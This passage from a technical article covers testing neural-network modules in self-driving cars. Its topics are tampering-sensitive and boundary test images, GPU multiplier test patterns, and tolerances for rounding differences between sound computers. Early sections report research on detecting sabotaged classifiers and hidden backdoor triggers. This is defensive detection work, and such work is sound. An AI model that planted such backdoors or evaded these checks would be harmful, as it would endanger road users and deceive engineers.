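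For the confidence in the sign example, this measure is about 0.0028 at the clear stop sign and 0.082 at the input just inside the boundary, roughly 29 times as high. Searching for sensitive inputs can therefore lead towards a decision boundary, even though the formula has no term for one.

A single image is often not enough, because changes to the weights leading out of a unit have no effect on the answer if the unit's output is zero for that image. He and colleagues generated 100 sensitive images and chose a few to activate as many units as possible, adding at each step the image that activated the most units not yet covered. In a face-recognition network, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 units, or 80.5 per cent.

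They tested the method on a traffic-sign network that they had sabotaged to misread stop signs but still recognise other signs. Two sensitive images chosen for coverage exposed the change in almost every trial, and two sensitive images chosen at random did so in 92.9 per cent. Two ordinary images exposed it in only 10.6 per cent. The method also detected a hidden trigger in the face-recognition network, at a rate of 99.8 per cent with two images. These images did not contain the trigger, but they still exposed it because planting it had changed the weights. The method works only if the expected outputs come from a clean network.

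The search considered only the weights of the last layer, on the grounds that every attack the researchers knew of changed that layer. A bit flip or a faulty update may leave it alone. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, addressed all the parameters. They call a parameter θ activated by an image x if the derivative of the output with respect to θ is not zero. If Pᵢ is the set of parameters that image i activates, the coverage of n images is

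(number of parameters in P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) / (total number of parameters).

This aim is stricter than activating every unit. One image may activate a unit in one layer and another image a unit in the next layer, so the set covers both units. But if no image activates both at once, changing the weight between them never affects an answer.

Luo and colleagues first selected images from the training set, repeatedly adding the one that activated the most parameters not yet covered. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, 20 images activated 82 per cent of the parameters. Going from 20 images to 10,000 added only 4 percentage points, and no image in the training set activated the last 8 per cent or so.

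They generated new images to reach the rest. The program removes the parameters already covered, starts with blank images, one per class, and adjusts their pixels until the remaining network classifies each correctly. Each step is

x ← x − η ∂J/∂x,

where J measures how far the answer is from the intended class and η is the step size. Training works in the same way, except that it adjusts the parameters and leaves the images alone. With 30 images, selection alone activated 84 per cent of the parameters, generation alone 76 per cent and the combination 92 per cent.

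Activating a parameter doesn't guarantee that a small change to it will alter the answer, so detection rates matter more than how many parameters the images activate. When an attack changed a single bias, Luo and colleagues detected 87.2 per cent of changes with 20 images chosen to activate parameters, and 95.7 per cent with 50. With images chosen to activate units instead, they detected 58.3 and 82.8 per cent.

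Later researchers targeted decision boundaries directly. In a ten-class network, an image can lie where two classes tie or where all ten do. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, argue that an image where all ten tie is more sensitive to tampering. They assume that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction, and derive an expected sensitivity of log k for an image at which k classes tie, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. Intuitively, if a change reshuffled k tied scores at random, the original winner would stay on top with probability 1/k, so the predicted class would change half the time with two tied classes and nine times out of ten with ten.

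Their program adjusts a natural image to maximise −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ, where yᵢ is the network's probability for class i and the sum runs over the k chosen classes. The sum is largest when those classes are equally likely. For a subtle attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, one image at a two-class boundary detected the change in 35.7 per cent of trials, and one at a ten-class boundary in 65.2 per cent. Five images at boundaries where enough classes meet detected every attack in the study 100 per cent of the time. Generating an image took 8.41 seconds for a model with about 300 million parameters, compared with 193 seconds for the VerIDeep method.

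*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) refined the search again by looking for places where the boundary is steep, meaning that the outputs respond strongly to changes, and by spreading the images along the boundary so that they don't all test the same part of it. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared methods across 270 modified models. These two boundary methods raised the chance of a changed label by 39 and 42 percentage points over ordinary images, while the original sensitive samples raised it by only 6. However, the property that makes such inputs sensitive also makes them easier to recognise.

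Nearly all these results concern classifiers that return a single label. An object detector has a similar boundary where its confidence in an object is just above the reporting threshold, and a planner has one where it favours braking and continuing almost equally. Engineers could use the same mathematics to search for inputs near these boundaries, but the detection rates for classifiers do not apply to object detectors or planners.

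A test image's sensitivity is a drawback when the module is supposed to change. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a malicious change from a legitimate update, so the owner must generate new images after every update. In a car that learns on the road, a boundary image could change class after the first harmless training step. Boundary images therefore suit a network that stays fixed between downloads.

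### Images that test the multipliers

None of these searches takes account of which circuit performs a calculation. In *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs* (2023), Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino and NVIDIA designed images to test the multipliers of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs many neural networks. A network spends most of its time on convolutions, in which the processor slides small grids of weights over an image, multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it and adds up the products.

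Some multiplications give the correct result despite a fault. Suppose the lowest output line of a simple integer multiplier is stuck at 1. The product 3 × 5 = 15 is 1111 in binary, so the lowest bit should be 1 and the result is correct. The product 3 × 4 = 12 is 1100, but the fault changes it to 1101, or 13. Engineers use automatic test pattern generation, in which a program searches a circuit description for inputs that expose each listed fault.

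Normally, the program may choose both numbers, the weight and the colour value. He, Uezono and Li did this for a neural-network accelerator in 2021, but a test could require more than 6,000 special networks and up to 600 MB of storage. Loading so many weights takes time, so the test could run only when the system was starting or resetting. Ruospo and colleagues later kept the weights of a trained image classifier and let the program choose only the colour value. The computer can then run test images between ordinary ones without loading anything else.

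Fixed weights make some faults impossible to detect. If the only available weight in the integer example is 4, the lowest bit of every product is 0, so no colour value can reveal that the line carrying that bit is stuck at 0. A large set of different weights reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a design with the same limit. It tests an accelerator with four fixed inputs and whatever weights the network has just loaded, and its fault coverage cannot reach 100 per cent because those weights don't exercise every stuck-at fault.

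Ruospo and colleagues built their images in three steps. First, they worked out which multiplier handles which colour value and weight. They based this on the NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer whose GPU has 128 cores with one multiplier each. NVIDIA has not published how its standard software library assigns this work, so they modified another NVIDIA library whose details are public. With the modified library, each core performed 3,456 multiplications in the first layer of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and used all 432 of the layer's weights at least once.

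Software usually surrounds an image with zeros so that the grid of weights can slide over its edges. On some cores, certain weights are multiplied only by these zeros, which a test image cannot change. The researchers excluded those weights, leaving 144 for ResNet-20.

In the second step, the pattern generator searched for a colour value to pair with each of these weights. It found 128 useful pairs, which together detect 93.58 per cent of the 12,510 stuck-at faults in the multiplier. With these weights, 3.89 per cent of the faults were untestable.

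The third step turned the numbers into images. For each core and each pair, the program listed the positions where that core would multiply the pair's weight by a colour value. It wrote the required value into the first free position, or started a new image if none was free. The 128 pairs for each of 128 cores make 16,384 values, and a 32 by 32 colour image holds 3,072, so at least six images were necessary. The program used six, and it used eight for DenseNet-121, a larger classifier.

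The rest of each image's calculations also exercised the multipliers, so the final coverage was slightly higher than the pattern generator predicted. The researchers compared their images with the same number of checkerboards, random images and ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Six images for ResNet-20 | Average stuck-at fault coverage of the multipliers |
|---|---|
| Generated test images | 94.7% |
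| Random images | 85.0% |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 84.6% |
| Checkerboard images | 81.3% |

Ordinary pictures detected about 85 per cent of the faults because they involve thousands of different multiplications. The six special images detected 94.74 per cent on average. They take 0.35 milliseconds to run and occupy 467 kB with their expected outputs. The eight images for DenseNet-121 detected 95.46 per cent. Since a GPU uses the same multipliers for later layers, a test in the first layer checks hardware that the whole network needs.

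These figures come from simulation. The simulated circuit was an open-source multiplier used in place of NVIDIA's own, whose gate-level design was not part of the study. The networks classify tiny images, and the tests cover only multipliers, not the adders, memory or control circuits. The tests also depend on how work is assigned to cores. If a software update changes that assignment, the values chosen for particular multipliers may reach the wrong ones, and coverage may fall without any change in the expected output.

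### Reading the result at an inner layer or at the end

Ruospo and colleagues read the result right after the first layer, before the rest of the network can hide an error. Where a layer replaces negative numbers with zero, a fault that turns −3 into −2.5 disappears. Errors can also disappear in layers that keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, and in the final decision, which keeps only the winning class. To check that errors would show in the first layer's output, they converted faults in one multiplier into equivalent errors in the image. If a faulty multiplier returns Ô for the weight W, a working multiplier would also return Ô if the colour value were Ô/W. Every fault that the circuit simulation had detected changed the first layer's output.

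The price of this early reading is storage. A 32 by 32 image with three colours and four bytes per value takes up

32 × 32 × 3 × 4 = 12,288 bytes.

The first layer of ResNet-20 has 16 channels, each a grid of results from one set of weights, so the expected output takes up

32 × 32 × 16 × 4 = 65,536 bytes.

Six of each come to 466,944 bytes, the 467 kB in the paper, and the expected outputs account for 84 per cent of it.

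A car's camera image is far larger. Take an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels and a first layer with 64 channels that moves its grid two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the result. In 32-bit numbers, one expected output requires

960 × 540 × 64 × 4 = 132,710,400 bytes,

or about 133 MB. Six would need about 796 MB. The camera image itself, at one byte per colour value, takes up only 6.2 MB, so a single first-layer answer uses as much memory as 21 images. A full-size image does have room for more patterns. Its 6.2 million colour values could hold 128 patterns for each of 48,600 multipliers, if the assignment of work allowed it, so a car might need only one such image rather than six.

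Reading only the final output almost eliminates the storage problem, but it works only if errors reach that output. To make this more likely, Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices*, combined hardware patterns with a boundary image. They placed 21 generated patterns, meant to trigger the faults, in an otherwise random image and kept those pixels fixed. A program then adjusted the remaining pixels for 8,000 steps, until the network gave all ten classes nearly equal scores. The near-equal scores were meant to let even a small error change which class scored highest.

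The test ran in simulation on a microcontroller with a single integer multiplier, using LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The image takes up 1 KiB and the expected scores another ten bytes. The test revealed 96.01 per cent of 551 stuck-at faults, sampled from 3,216, through a change in the predicted digit.

An ordinary picture of a digit revealed 94.93 per cent of the faults, so the special image revealed only about six more of the 551. The gain was small because almost any varied image will include most of the useful pairs. Only 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers are possible, and the first layer alone performs 117,600 multiplications on the same circuit. An image containing only the hardware patterns did worst, at 90.40 per cent. Its patterns triggered faults in the first layer, but the errors were often too small to change the predicted digit.

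The special image had a clearer advantage when the researchers read the scores as well. With it, 96.92 per cent of the faults changed the top score by at least 10 per cent, compared with 91.48 per cent with the ordinary digit. On traffic signs, He and colleagues had found a similar benefit: one sensitive image detected sabotage in 87.7 per cent of trials from the top label alone, and in all trials from the top three labels. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) notes that its own checker kept only the predicted class, so it could not detect an error that left that class unchanged.

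Near-ties also raise the risk of false alarms. On the microcontroller, eight of the ten digits received exactly the same score, 10.16 per cent, so any harmless difference in rounding could change which digit scored highest. This risk is manageable where the arithmetic gives exactly the same result every time. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes such a system, which detects road crossings on a reprogrammable chip and uses 20 stored test inputs in its self-test. The chip's scores and decisions on 639 further images all matched those of an exact software model. Where rounding can vary, the tolerance has to allow for it, which makes the test somewhat less sensitive.

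A third option is to read all the final outputs but compare only a summary of them. Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, generate one image for which a sound network's output scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The monitor runs the image, calculates the actual mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes

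D = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1. If a fault changes them to 0.1 and 1.1, D rises to about 0.015. The test fails if D reaches a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.0001 and 0.0000001 in one comparison. The monitor doesn't need to store any expected scores, because the expected mean and standard deviation are always 0 and 1.

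Ahmed and Tahoori simulated memristor chips, which store weights as electrical conductances and multiply inside the memory. They tested networks of up to 201 layers, with 1,000 simulated chips for each level of damage. They detected the damage on virtually every chip with random variation in its weights, but missed a few chips with small numbers of flipped bits. Their "fault coverage" is the share of chips with damage throughout the network that fail the test, so it is not comparable with the share of individual stuck-at faults that Ruospo and colleagues detected in a multiplier.

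The reported storage of 0.0123 MB also needs qualification. It equals the size of a 32 by 32 colour image with four bytes per value. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures usually processed at 224 by 224 pixels. An image of that size would need about 0.6 MB, which is still very little.

The summary can miss serious errors. If a fault swapped the scores for "stop sign" and "speed limit", the mean and standard deviation would not change. Ahmed and Tahoori advise using the method only with about 20 or more output classes, because a mean and standard deviation from a few numbers are unreliable. The method would suit a network that labels many kinds of object, but not a driving network that outputs only a steering command and an acceleration.

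### A mixed set for a car

No single type of image covers everything a car needs to check, so a reasonable test set for a camera network that stays fixed between downloads would combine three types.

| Test input | How engineers obtain it | Where the monitor reads the result | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday safety scene | Select recordings, and alter some for rain or darkness | Final output, such as objects or a path | Shows failures with an obvious meaning on the road |
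| Boundary input | Alter a recording until classes or decisions nearly tie | Final classes and scores | Reveals small parameter changes that clear scenes hide |
| Hardware pattern | Generate pixel values for the network's fixed weights | First layer, or final scores if errors reach them | Exercises circuits that ordinary scenes test incompletely |

The everyday scenes should include a pedestrian, a stop sign, a red light and an obstacle that the car can avoid only by changing its course or speed. Engineers can use Meng and colleagues' method to choose among many recordings of each, keeping those whose results change most often in damaged copies of the network. A failure on one of these scenes is a strong reason to stop autonomous driving, because the network has just mishandled a situation it must handle correctly. But the traffic-sign experiment suggests that a few ordinary images would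 miss most subtle sabotage.

Boundary inputs fill that gap. Engineers could generate many of them, on both sides of several boundaries, and keep the ones that together activate the most parameters. A failure on a boundary input shows that the network or its arithmetic has changed, though the car might still drive well. If all the everyday scenes pass, the failure is a reason to investigate further rather than proof of danger.

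The monitor must insert the hardware patterns at a different point from the other images, after the step that converts camera data for the network, because the pattern generator may produce values that an 8-bit camera cannot. Ruospo and colleagues stored each colour value as a 32-bit number. Engineers also cannot use ordinary lossy compression for these patterns, because it would destroy them by changing individual pixel values. They can use it for everyday and boundary images if they calculate the expected outputs from the decompressed versions.

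Twenty everyday scenes and 20 boundary inputs at 1920 by 1080 pixels take up about 249 MB before compression, and their expected final outputs add little. One full-size hardware image, used to test the multipliers, takes up 25 MB in 32-bit numbers, and its expected first-layer output takes up another 133 MB. This single test would need more than half as much memory as the other 40 images combined.

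If a module learns while the car is in use, its test would have to rely mainly on everyday scenes. Each learning step can change the first-layer weights on which the hardware patterns depend, and can shift the decision boundaries. The module should still recognize a clear stop sign, however much it has learned.

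## Storing the expected outputs and setting the tolerances

For every test input, the secure monitor needs a stored expected output and a limit on how far the module's output may differ from it. A limit that is too narrow will disable self-driving in cars with nothing wrong, while one that is too wide will let damaged modules pass. A learned module can also give slightly different outputs for the same input on two computers that are both working correctly, so engineers have to allow for this variation, which is rarely a problem when testing a cipher.

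### Why a sound module may not repeat its answer

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and they round each sum to fit. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

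The software library determines how a graphics processor divides a long sum among its many circuits. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), libraries select from many routines based on the chip and the size of the calculation. NVIDIA's matrix circuits also round intermediate results differently from one generation to the next. They typically process nominally 32-bit numbers in a shorter format, TF32, unless a programmer turns it off. TF32 keeps about three significant decimal digits of each input instead of about seven.

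These differences rarely matter at full precision. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four software packages that prepare trained networks for phones, servers and other devices. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed any decision on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences, although the raw scores moved by up to 0.0045. With TF32, the most affected network changed nine of its 7,854 decisions.

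Many networks on small computers run on 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) instead, which are faster and take up less memory. The conversion divides each value x by a scale s and rounds:

q = round(x / s).

With a scale of s = 0.1, the value 3.14 becomes 31, which stands for 3.1. Engineers choose the scales by running sample images through the network. In Rane's tests, one INT8 version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changed 4.07 per cent of the original's decisions. Its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, because it corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones. Two INT8 versions made with the same software but different sample images disagreed on 3.44 per cent of the test images.

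In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) found that two finished INT8 classifiers produced byte-for-byte identical outputs, on 500 images each, on two ARM processors that use different instructions for the sums. One might expect this, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. Some Intel-type processors behave differently, the researchers explain, because one of their instructions adds two products and stores the result in 16 bits, which can hold nothing above 32,767. For example, the instruction cuts the sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900 to 32,767. Whether this happens depends on which products the software pairs.

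*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026), a study from the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, found differences between ARM processors too. When two computers ran the same INT8 file with the same whole-number routines, their classifications agreed on all 1,000 images. With different routines, they agreed on 958 to 965, whereas the 32-bit version agreed on all 1,000. Shin traces the disagreement to the step after the addition, when the software rescales the sum and rounds it back to 8 bits. The two studies are compatible if the ARM chips in the first one added differently but rounded alike. For a carmaker, the routine matters more than the make of chip. Shin also notes that safety designs often pair two different kinds of computer whose outputs are supposed to agree. With INT8, comparing those outputs would require a tolerance even if both computers were working correctly.

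Most of the changed decisions were close calls, at least in conversions that preserved accuracy. In one typical case, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 14 per cent and "cocker spaniel" 12 per cent, while the converted network gave the spaniel 16 per cent and the retriever 12. One INT8 conversion changed 51 of the original network's 200 closest decisions, but only 10 of 200 chosen at random. Boundary inputs, which are good at exposing faults, are therefore also the most likely to produce a different decision after a harmless conversion.

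### Recording the answers, and what Zoox checked first

The expected outputs should therefore come from the converted network, running on a fault-free copy of the vehicle's computer. The tolerance then has to cover only the variation between fault-free cars, not the much larger effect of conversion. A laboratory machine is a poor substitute for the vehicle's computer, because matrix circuits add and round at points where an ordinary processor does not, which *Hawkeye* (2026) explains makes them hard to imitate in software. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), which describes a network for spotting unexpected objects on the road, reports one numerical instability that the researchers had to fix but that did not occur on their desktop graphics card.

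However, recording from the converted network has a serious drawback, because any conversion mistake becomes part of the expected outputs. Shin reports an extreme case in which a Qualcomm processor ignored the scales supplied with an INT8 network, and accuracy fell from 75 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The network still compiled and ran without an error message. If a carmaker had recorded its expected outputs from that network, every car would have passed the check despite the fault.

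So engineers need to compare the converted network with the original before they record anything. Zoox, a robotaxi company, described its tools for this on NVIDIA's developer site. Its networks for cameras, lidar, radar and prediction mostly run in TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for fast inference, which made them 2 to 6 times faster in 32-bit arithmetic and 9 to 19 times faster in 8-bit integer arithmetic (INT8). Zoox's first tool runs both networks on the same input and reports the distribution of differences between their outputs. If the differences look suspicious, a second tool converts the network up to each intermediate operation in turn and reports the median and maximum error there. Engineers can then plot these errors and look for the problem where they suddenly rise.

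Zoox found a bug with this kind of search. It noticed slightly worse results from a network that labels every part of an image, and compared the versions built with TensorRT 5.1 and 7.0 layer by layer. It traced the errors to the upsampling layers, which enlarge a coarse grid of results to a finer one. Zoox reproduced the problem in a smaller network and reported it to NVIDIA, which fixed it in version 7.1. Zoox also has an automated system that reconverts all its recorded models and checks their accuracy when Zoox upgrades the software.

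A more recent case shows why the size of an error alone doesn't identify its cause. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes a network that lost 3.24 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers moved it to a small NVIDIA computer in 16-bit arithmetic. Their other networks lost less than 0.4 points on the same computer. Only the first network contained an operation that warps one image to line up with another, and that operation gave wrong numbers without reporting a failure. The loss could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the lower precision, and widening the tolerance to allow for it would have hidden the bug.

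Matching the stored outputs on most inputs is not enough if the mismatches occur on inputs that require stopping. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026), a tiny driving network passed all five groups of simulated driving tasks in 16-bit form, but its INT8 version failed the two groups that required stopping.

Once the converted network has passed such tests, engineers can record its outputs, and they have to record them again after an update that changes them. The record for each test input should include the expected output, its tolerance, its scale, the software version and the type of chip. The scale is needed because some converted networks return codes instead of ordinary scores. One INT8 conversion in Rane's study returned whole-number codes, so a program that read the code 31 without its scale of 0.1 would treat it as a score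 of 31 instead of 3.1.

### Exact matching, hashes and tolerance bands

The simplest rule is to require an exact match with the stored output. This can work if the chip, the software and the workload are all the same. When Shin repeated one comparison 30 times, every repeat gave identical bits. Exact matching is also the only comparison possible with the hash functions in Jantz and Seltzer's patent. Hashing saves storage by replacing the 133 MB first-layer output for a full-size hardware pattern with a 32-byte SHA-256 hash. After a hash mismatch, though, the monitor cannot determine whether one number changed slightly or the entire output was nonsense.

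Exact matching fails when the arithmetic varies, as Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's experiment shows. They ran a small 32-bit classifier on one Raspberry Pi 5 with two different sets of software routines, and computed a SHA-256 hash of each output. All 1,000 pairs of hashes differed, but the predicted classes matched in every pair, so a monitor that compared hashes would have failed a sound network every time.

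Even if the monitor rounds the outputs before hashing them, a small difference can still change the hash. If it rounds positions to the nearest 10 cm, 14.9 cm becomes 10 cm and 15.1 cm becomes 20 cm, and their hashes are unrelated. The manufacturer could store a hash for each acceptable combination of rounded values, but if 20 values might each round either way, a single test input would need 2²⁰ hashes, or about a million.

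A tolerance band compares the numbers themselves. Software testers often use a limit with a fixed part and a proportional part:

|a − e| ≤ t_abs + t_rel × |e|,

where a is the actual value and e the expected one. The fixed part prevents a trivial difference in a number close to zero from counting as a large percentage error. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of inconsistencies between AI chips, uses a fixed part of 0.0005 and a proportional part of 0.0001. For an expected raw score of 20, the limit is 0.0005 + 0.002 = 0.0025. The 32-bit difference of 0.0045 in Rane's study would have exceeded it, although none of those conversions changed a decision. Limits borrowed from a software test suite are therefore not a safe choice for a car. Engineers have to measure how much sound vehicle computers vary.

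The tolerance also depends on where the monitor reads the result. In a 50-image test, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that on average only the first 2.6 of the 23 fraction bits agreed after the network's first layer, but 15.3 agreed at the output, because later layers had smoothed out much of the rounding difference. A hardware test that reads the first layer therefore needs either identical routines in every car or a wider proportional tolerance.

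Widening a tolerance doesn't remove every disagreement. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) compared 32-bit results from a processor with those from a graphics card and from compiled versions of the same networks. Widening the fixed tolerance a thousandfold, from 0.000001 to 0.001, raised the number of passing comparisons only from 120 to 124 out of 168. Most of the failures must have been larger than ordinary rounding errors, and Li attributes many of them to software that broke ties differently or supported only some operations.

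### Measuring closeness for each kind of output

The monitor needs a number for the difference between two outputs before it can apply a tolerance, and the right measure depends on the type of output.

| Output | Measure of difference | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | Largest change in any score | Same top class, and every \|aᵢ − eᵢ\| ≤ t |
| Boxes around objects | Overlap, IoU = shared area / combined area | Same class and IoU ≥ a set minimum for every object, with none missing or added |
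| Path | Largest distance at any moment | Every ‖aₖ − eₖ‖ ≤ tₖ |
| Repeated random samples | Difference in the share of each manoeuvre, V = ½ Σ \|pᵢ − qᵢ\| | V ≤ t, and no forbidden manoeuvre |

For class scores, engineers can work out in advance whether harmless variation could change the winner. If no score moves by more than δ, the gap between the top two can shrink by at most 2δ. The class is then certain to stay the same if

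e₁ − e₂ > 2δ,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two highest expected scores. With δ = 0.0045, the gap must exceed 0.009. The boundary input in the earlier sign example had a gap of 0.010, so it would just qualify, and the fault that moved the gap by 0.025 would still change the class. A boundary input should therefore lie close to the boundary, but not closer than sound cars vary.

Box overlap, usually called IoU (intersection over union), is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. In the stop-sign example near the start, the expected box was 56 pixels square, and the car's box was one pixel taller and one pixel further right. The boxes share 3,080 pixels and together cover 3,248, so the IoU is 0.948. Shifting the expected box 4 pixels right and 4 down, which the 4-pixel tolerance allows, would give an IoU of 0.76. The same shift would give 0.34 for a distant sign 14 pixels wide and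 0.97 for a nearby one 560 pixels wide. An overlap limit therefore allows smaller shifts for smaller boxes, which is useful because a few pixels can correspond to many metres at long range.

*CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) gives an idea of how much boxes vary on hardware that works correctly. The researchers ran a detector that measures cucumbers on a laptop and on small computers. A 32-bit version on an NVIDIA computer reproduced the laptop's boxes exactly. A 16-bit version moved their centres by 0.69 pixels on average, and the lowest box overlap was 0.946. But the outlines it drew around the fruit overlapped by only 0.823 on average between computers, and by 0.447 in the worst case, so a tolerance that suits boxes may be useless for outlines from the same network.

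The monitor also has to match each output box to the right stored box. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, then keeps the one with the highest score and discards its neighbours. In Li's study, differences of less than 0.00001 changed the order of the proposals and so changed which boxes the detector kept. Sorting the proposals by score and then by position restored agreement. That rule settles exact ties, but two scores that differ by less than the rounding error could presumably still swap places.

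For paths, researchers often report the average distance between two series of points:

average = (‖a₁ − e₁‖ + … + ‖a_K − e_K‖) / K.

The monitor should check each point on the path, because an average difference can hide a brief swerve. For example, a path of 64 points over 6.4 seconds might match the stored one except at four points, where the car is 1.5 metres to the side. The average difference is only 4 × 1.5 / 64 ≈ 0.09 metres, but the largest is 1.5 metres, which is enough to hit a cyclist.

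The tolerance on the planned path can grow with time, since small differences in speed add up. It should also be stricter sideways than along the lane. A difference of half a metre along the lane after six seconds corresponds to a speed difference of 0.08 metres per second, which hardly matters on an open road, but the same distance sideways may put a wheel across the line. Requiring identical paths would be far too strict. *ASENA* (2026) describes converting a walking robot's navigation network to an 8-bit floating-point format. On 256 inputs, the first point of the path stayed the same in 90 per cent of cases, but the entire path stayed the same in only 75 per cent.

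### Planners that choose at random

Some planners start with random numbers and refine them in several steps into a plausible path, so each run can give a different one. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters, works this way. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared its paths with the paths cars actually drove over the next 6.4 seconds. A single sampled path was 1.705 metres away on average, and the closest of six was 0.767 metres away.

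"Best of six" is a reasonable way to measure whether a planner can find a good path, but it would be a dangerous pass rule because the test could pass even if five of the six paths left the road. A monitor has to check each path that the car might follow. The averages are also a poor guide to individual paths. When the researchers reduced the precision of the language part in an already accelerated version of the model, the two figures changed by a centimetre or less, but individual paths may have changed by more. They left the part that produces the path in 16-bit arithmetic because it was the most sensitive to numerical error.

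Fixing the seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers, makes those numbers repeat but doesn't guarantee the same output. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators, four of which turn random noise into a picture in much the same way. Exact repeats always gave identical pictures, but generating a picture as part of a batch instead of alone usually changed it. With SDXL, one of the best-known models, none of 888 batched pictures exactly matched the one generated alone, though the differences were small. Another model was unaffected in two of its three number formats.

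The experiment used pictures, so it doesn't show how far a car's path would move, but it does show what a fixed-seed test has to hold constant. If the car normally plans six paths at once, the test should do the same, because planning one alone may use different routines. The stored record needs the seed and batch size as well as the chip and software version.

Even then, a tiny rounding difference might make the planner switch from passing a parked van on the left to waiting behind it. Those paths are several metres apart, but both may be fine. Engineers can store several acceptable paths and accept the module's output if it stays close to any one of them from beginning to end. Averaging the stored paths would be a mistake, because a path halfway between waiting and passing might run into the van.

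The alternative is to leave the seed free and draw many samples. Suppose the approved planner waits behind the van in 70 per cent of samples and passes it in 30 per cent, and the planner in the car splits evenly. Then

V = ½ (|0.5 − 0.7| + |0.5 − 0.3|) = 0.2,

which means that a fifth of the samples have moved from one manoeuvre to the other. But chance alone causes sizeable differences in small samples. With n samples, an expected share p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7 and n = 50, that is 6.5 percentage points, so a limit of three standard deviations would allow any share from about 50 to 90 per cent. Narrowing it to 2 points either way takes around 5,000 samples.

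Rare mistakes are even harder to detect. If a damaged planner steers into the van in 5 per cent of its samples, the chance that six samples all miss the fault is 0.95⁶, or 74 per cent. With 50 samples, it falls to 8 per cent. On Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots, the accelerated Alpamayo needed 0.94 seconds for one path and 1.52 seconds for six. If each further path adds the same time, 50 would take between 6 and 7 seconds for a single test input. It is therefore better to use a fixed seed in the car and keep repeated sampling for the laboratory.

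### The child in the road

All of these tolerances are set around the module's own earlier answer, so they show whether the module has changed. Engineers can base them on measurements of cars in good working order. A range for safe driving is instead derived from traffic law and the physics of the car, and it shows whether a response is acceptable, regardless of how the module responded before.

The clearest example in Jantz and Seltzer's patent is of this second type. A child runs from right to left, 5 feet in front of the car. The acceptable outputs are braking to 0 mph within 4 feet and steering between 0 and 10 degrees to the right, to pass behind the child. If the child stops and turns around, the car should steer left instead. The example doesn't specify a starting speed or road condition, and the range cannot be right without them.

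A car that brakes at a constant rate stops in a distance d = v² / (2μg), where v is its speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the grip, the braking force as a fraction of the car's weight. The highest speed from which it can stop within d is therefore

v = √(2μgd).

A car with good tyres on dry asphalt can brake at about 0.8 g. The highest speed from which it can stop within four feet (1.22 metres) is therefore v = √(2 × 0.8 × 9.81 × 1.22) = 4.4 m/s, or just under 10 mph, assuming full braking from the first instant. If the system takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels a further 0.2v before it slows, and the highest speed drops to about 7 mph.

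| Grip | Highest speed for stopping in 4 feet, no delay | The same with a 0.2-second delay | Distance needed from 30 mph, with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (dry) | 9.8 mph | 6.9 mph | 14 m |
| 0.4 (wet, worn tyres) | 6.9 mph | 5.4 mph | 26 m |
| 0.1 (ice) | 3.5 mph | 3.0 mph | 94 m |

Even a perfect planner would fail this test every time if the simulated car obeyed physics, because stopping from 30 mph in 4 feet would take a deceleration of about 7.5 g. With instant full braking on a dry road, the car would still be travelling at 28 mph when it reached the child. Steering wouldn't help, because the car would cover the 5 feet in 0.11 seconds, and in that time it could move sideways by only about 5 cm, even using all the grip of its tyres.

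The example makes sense for a car creeping through a car park. For other speeds, the monitor could calculate the limit instead of storing a fixed one:

stopping distance ≤ vτ + v² / (2μg) + m,

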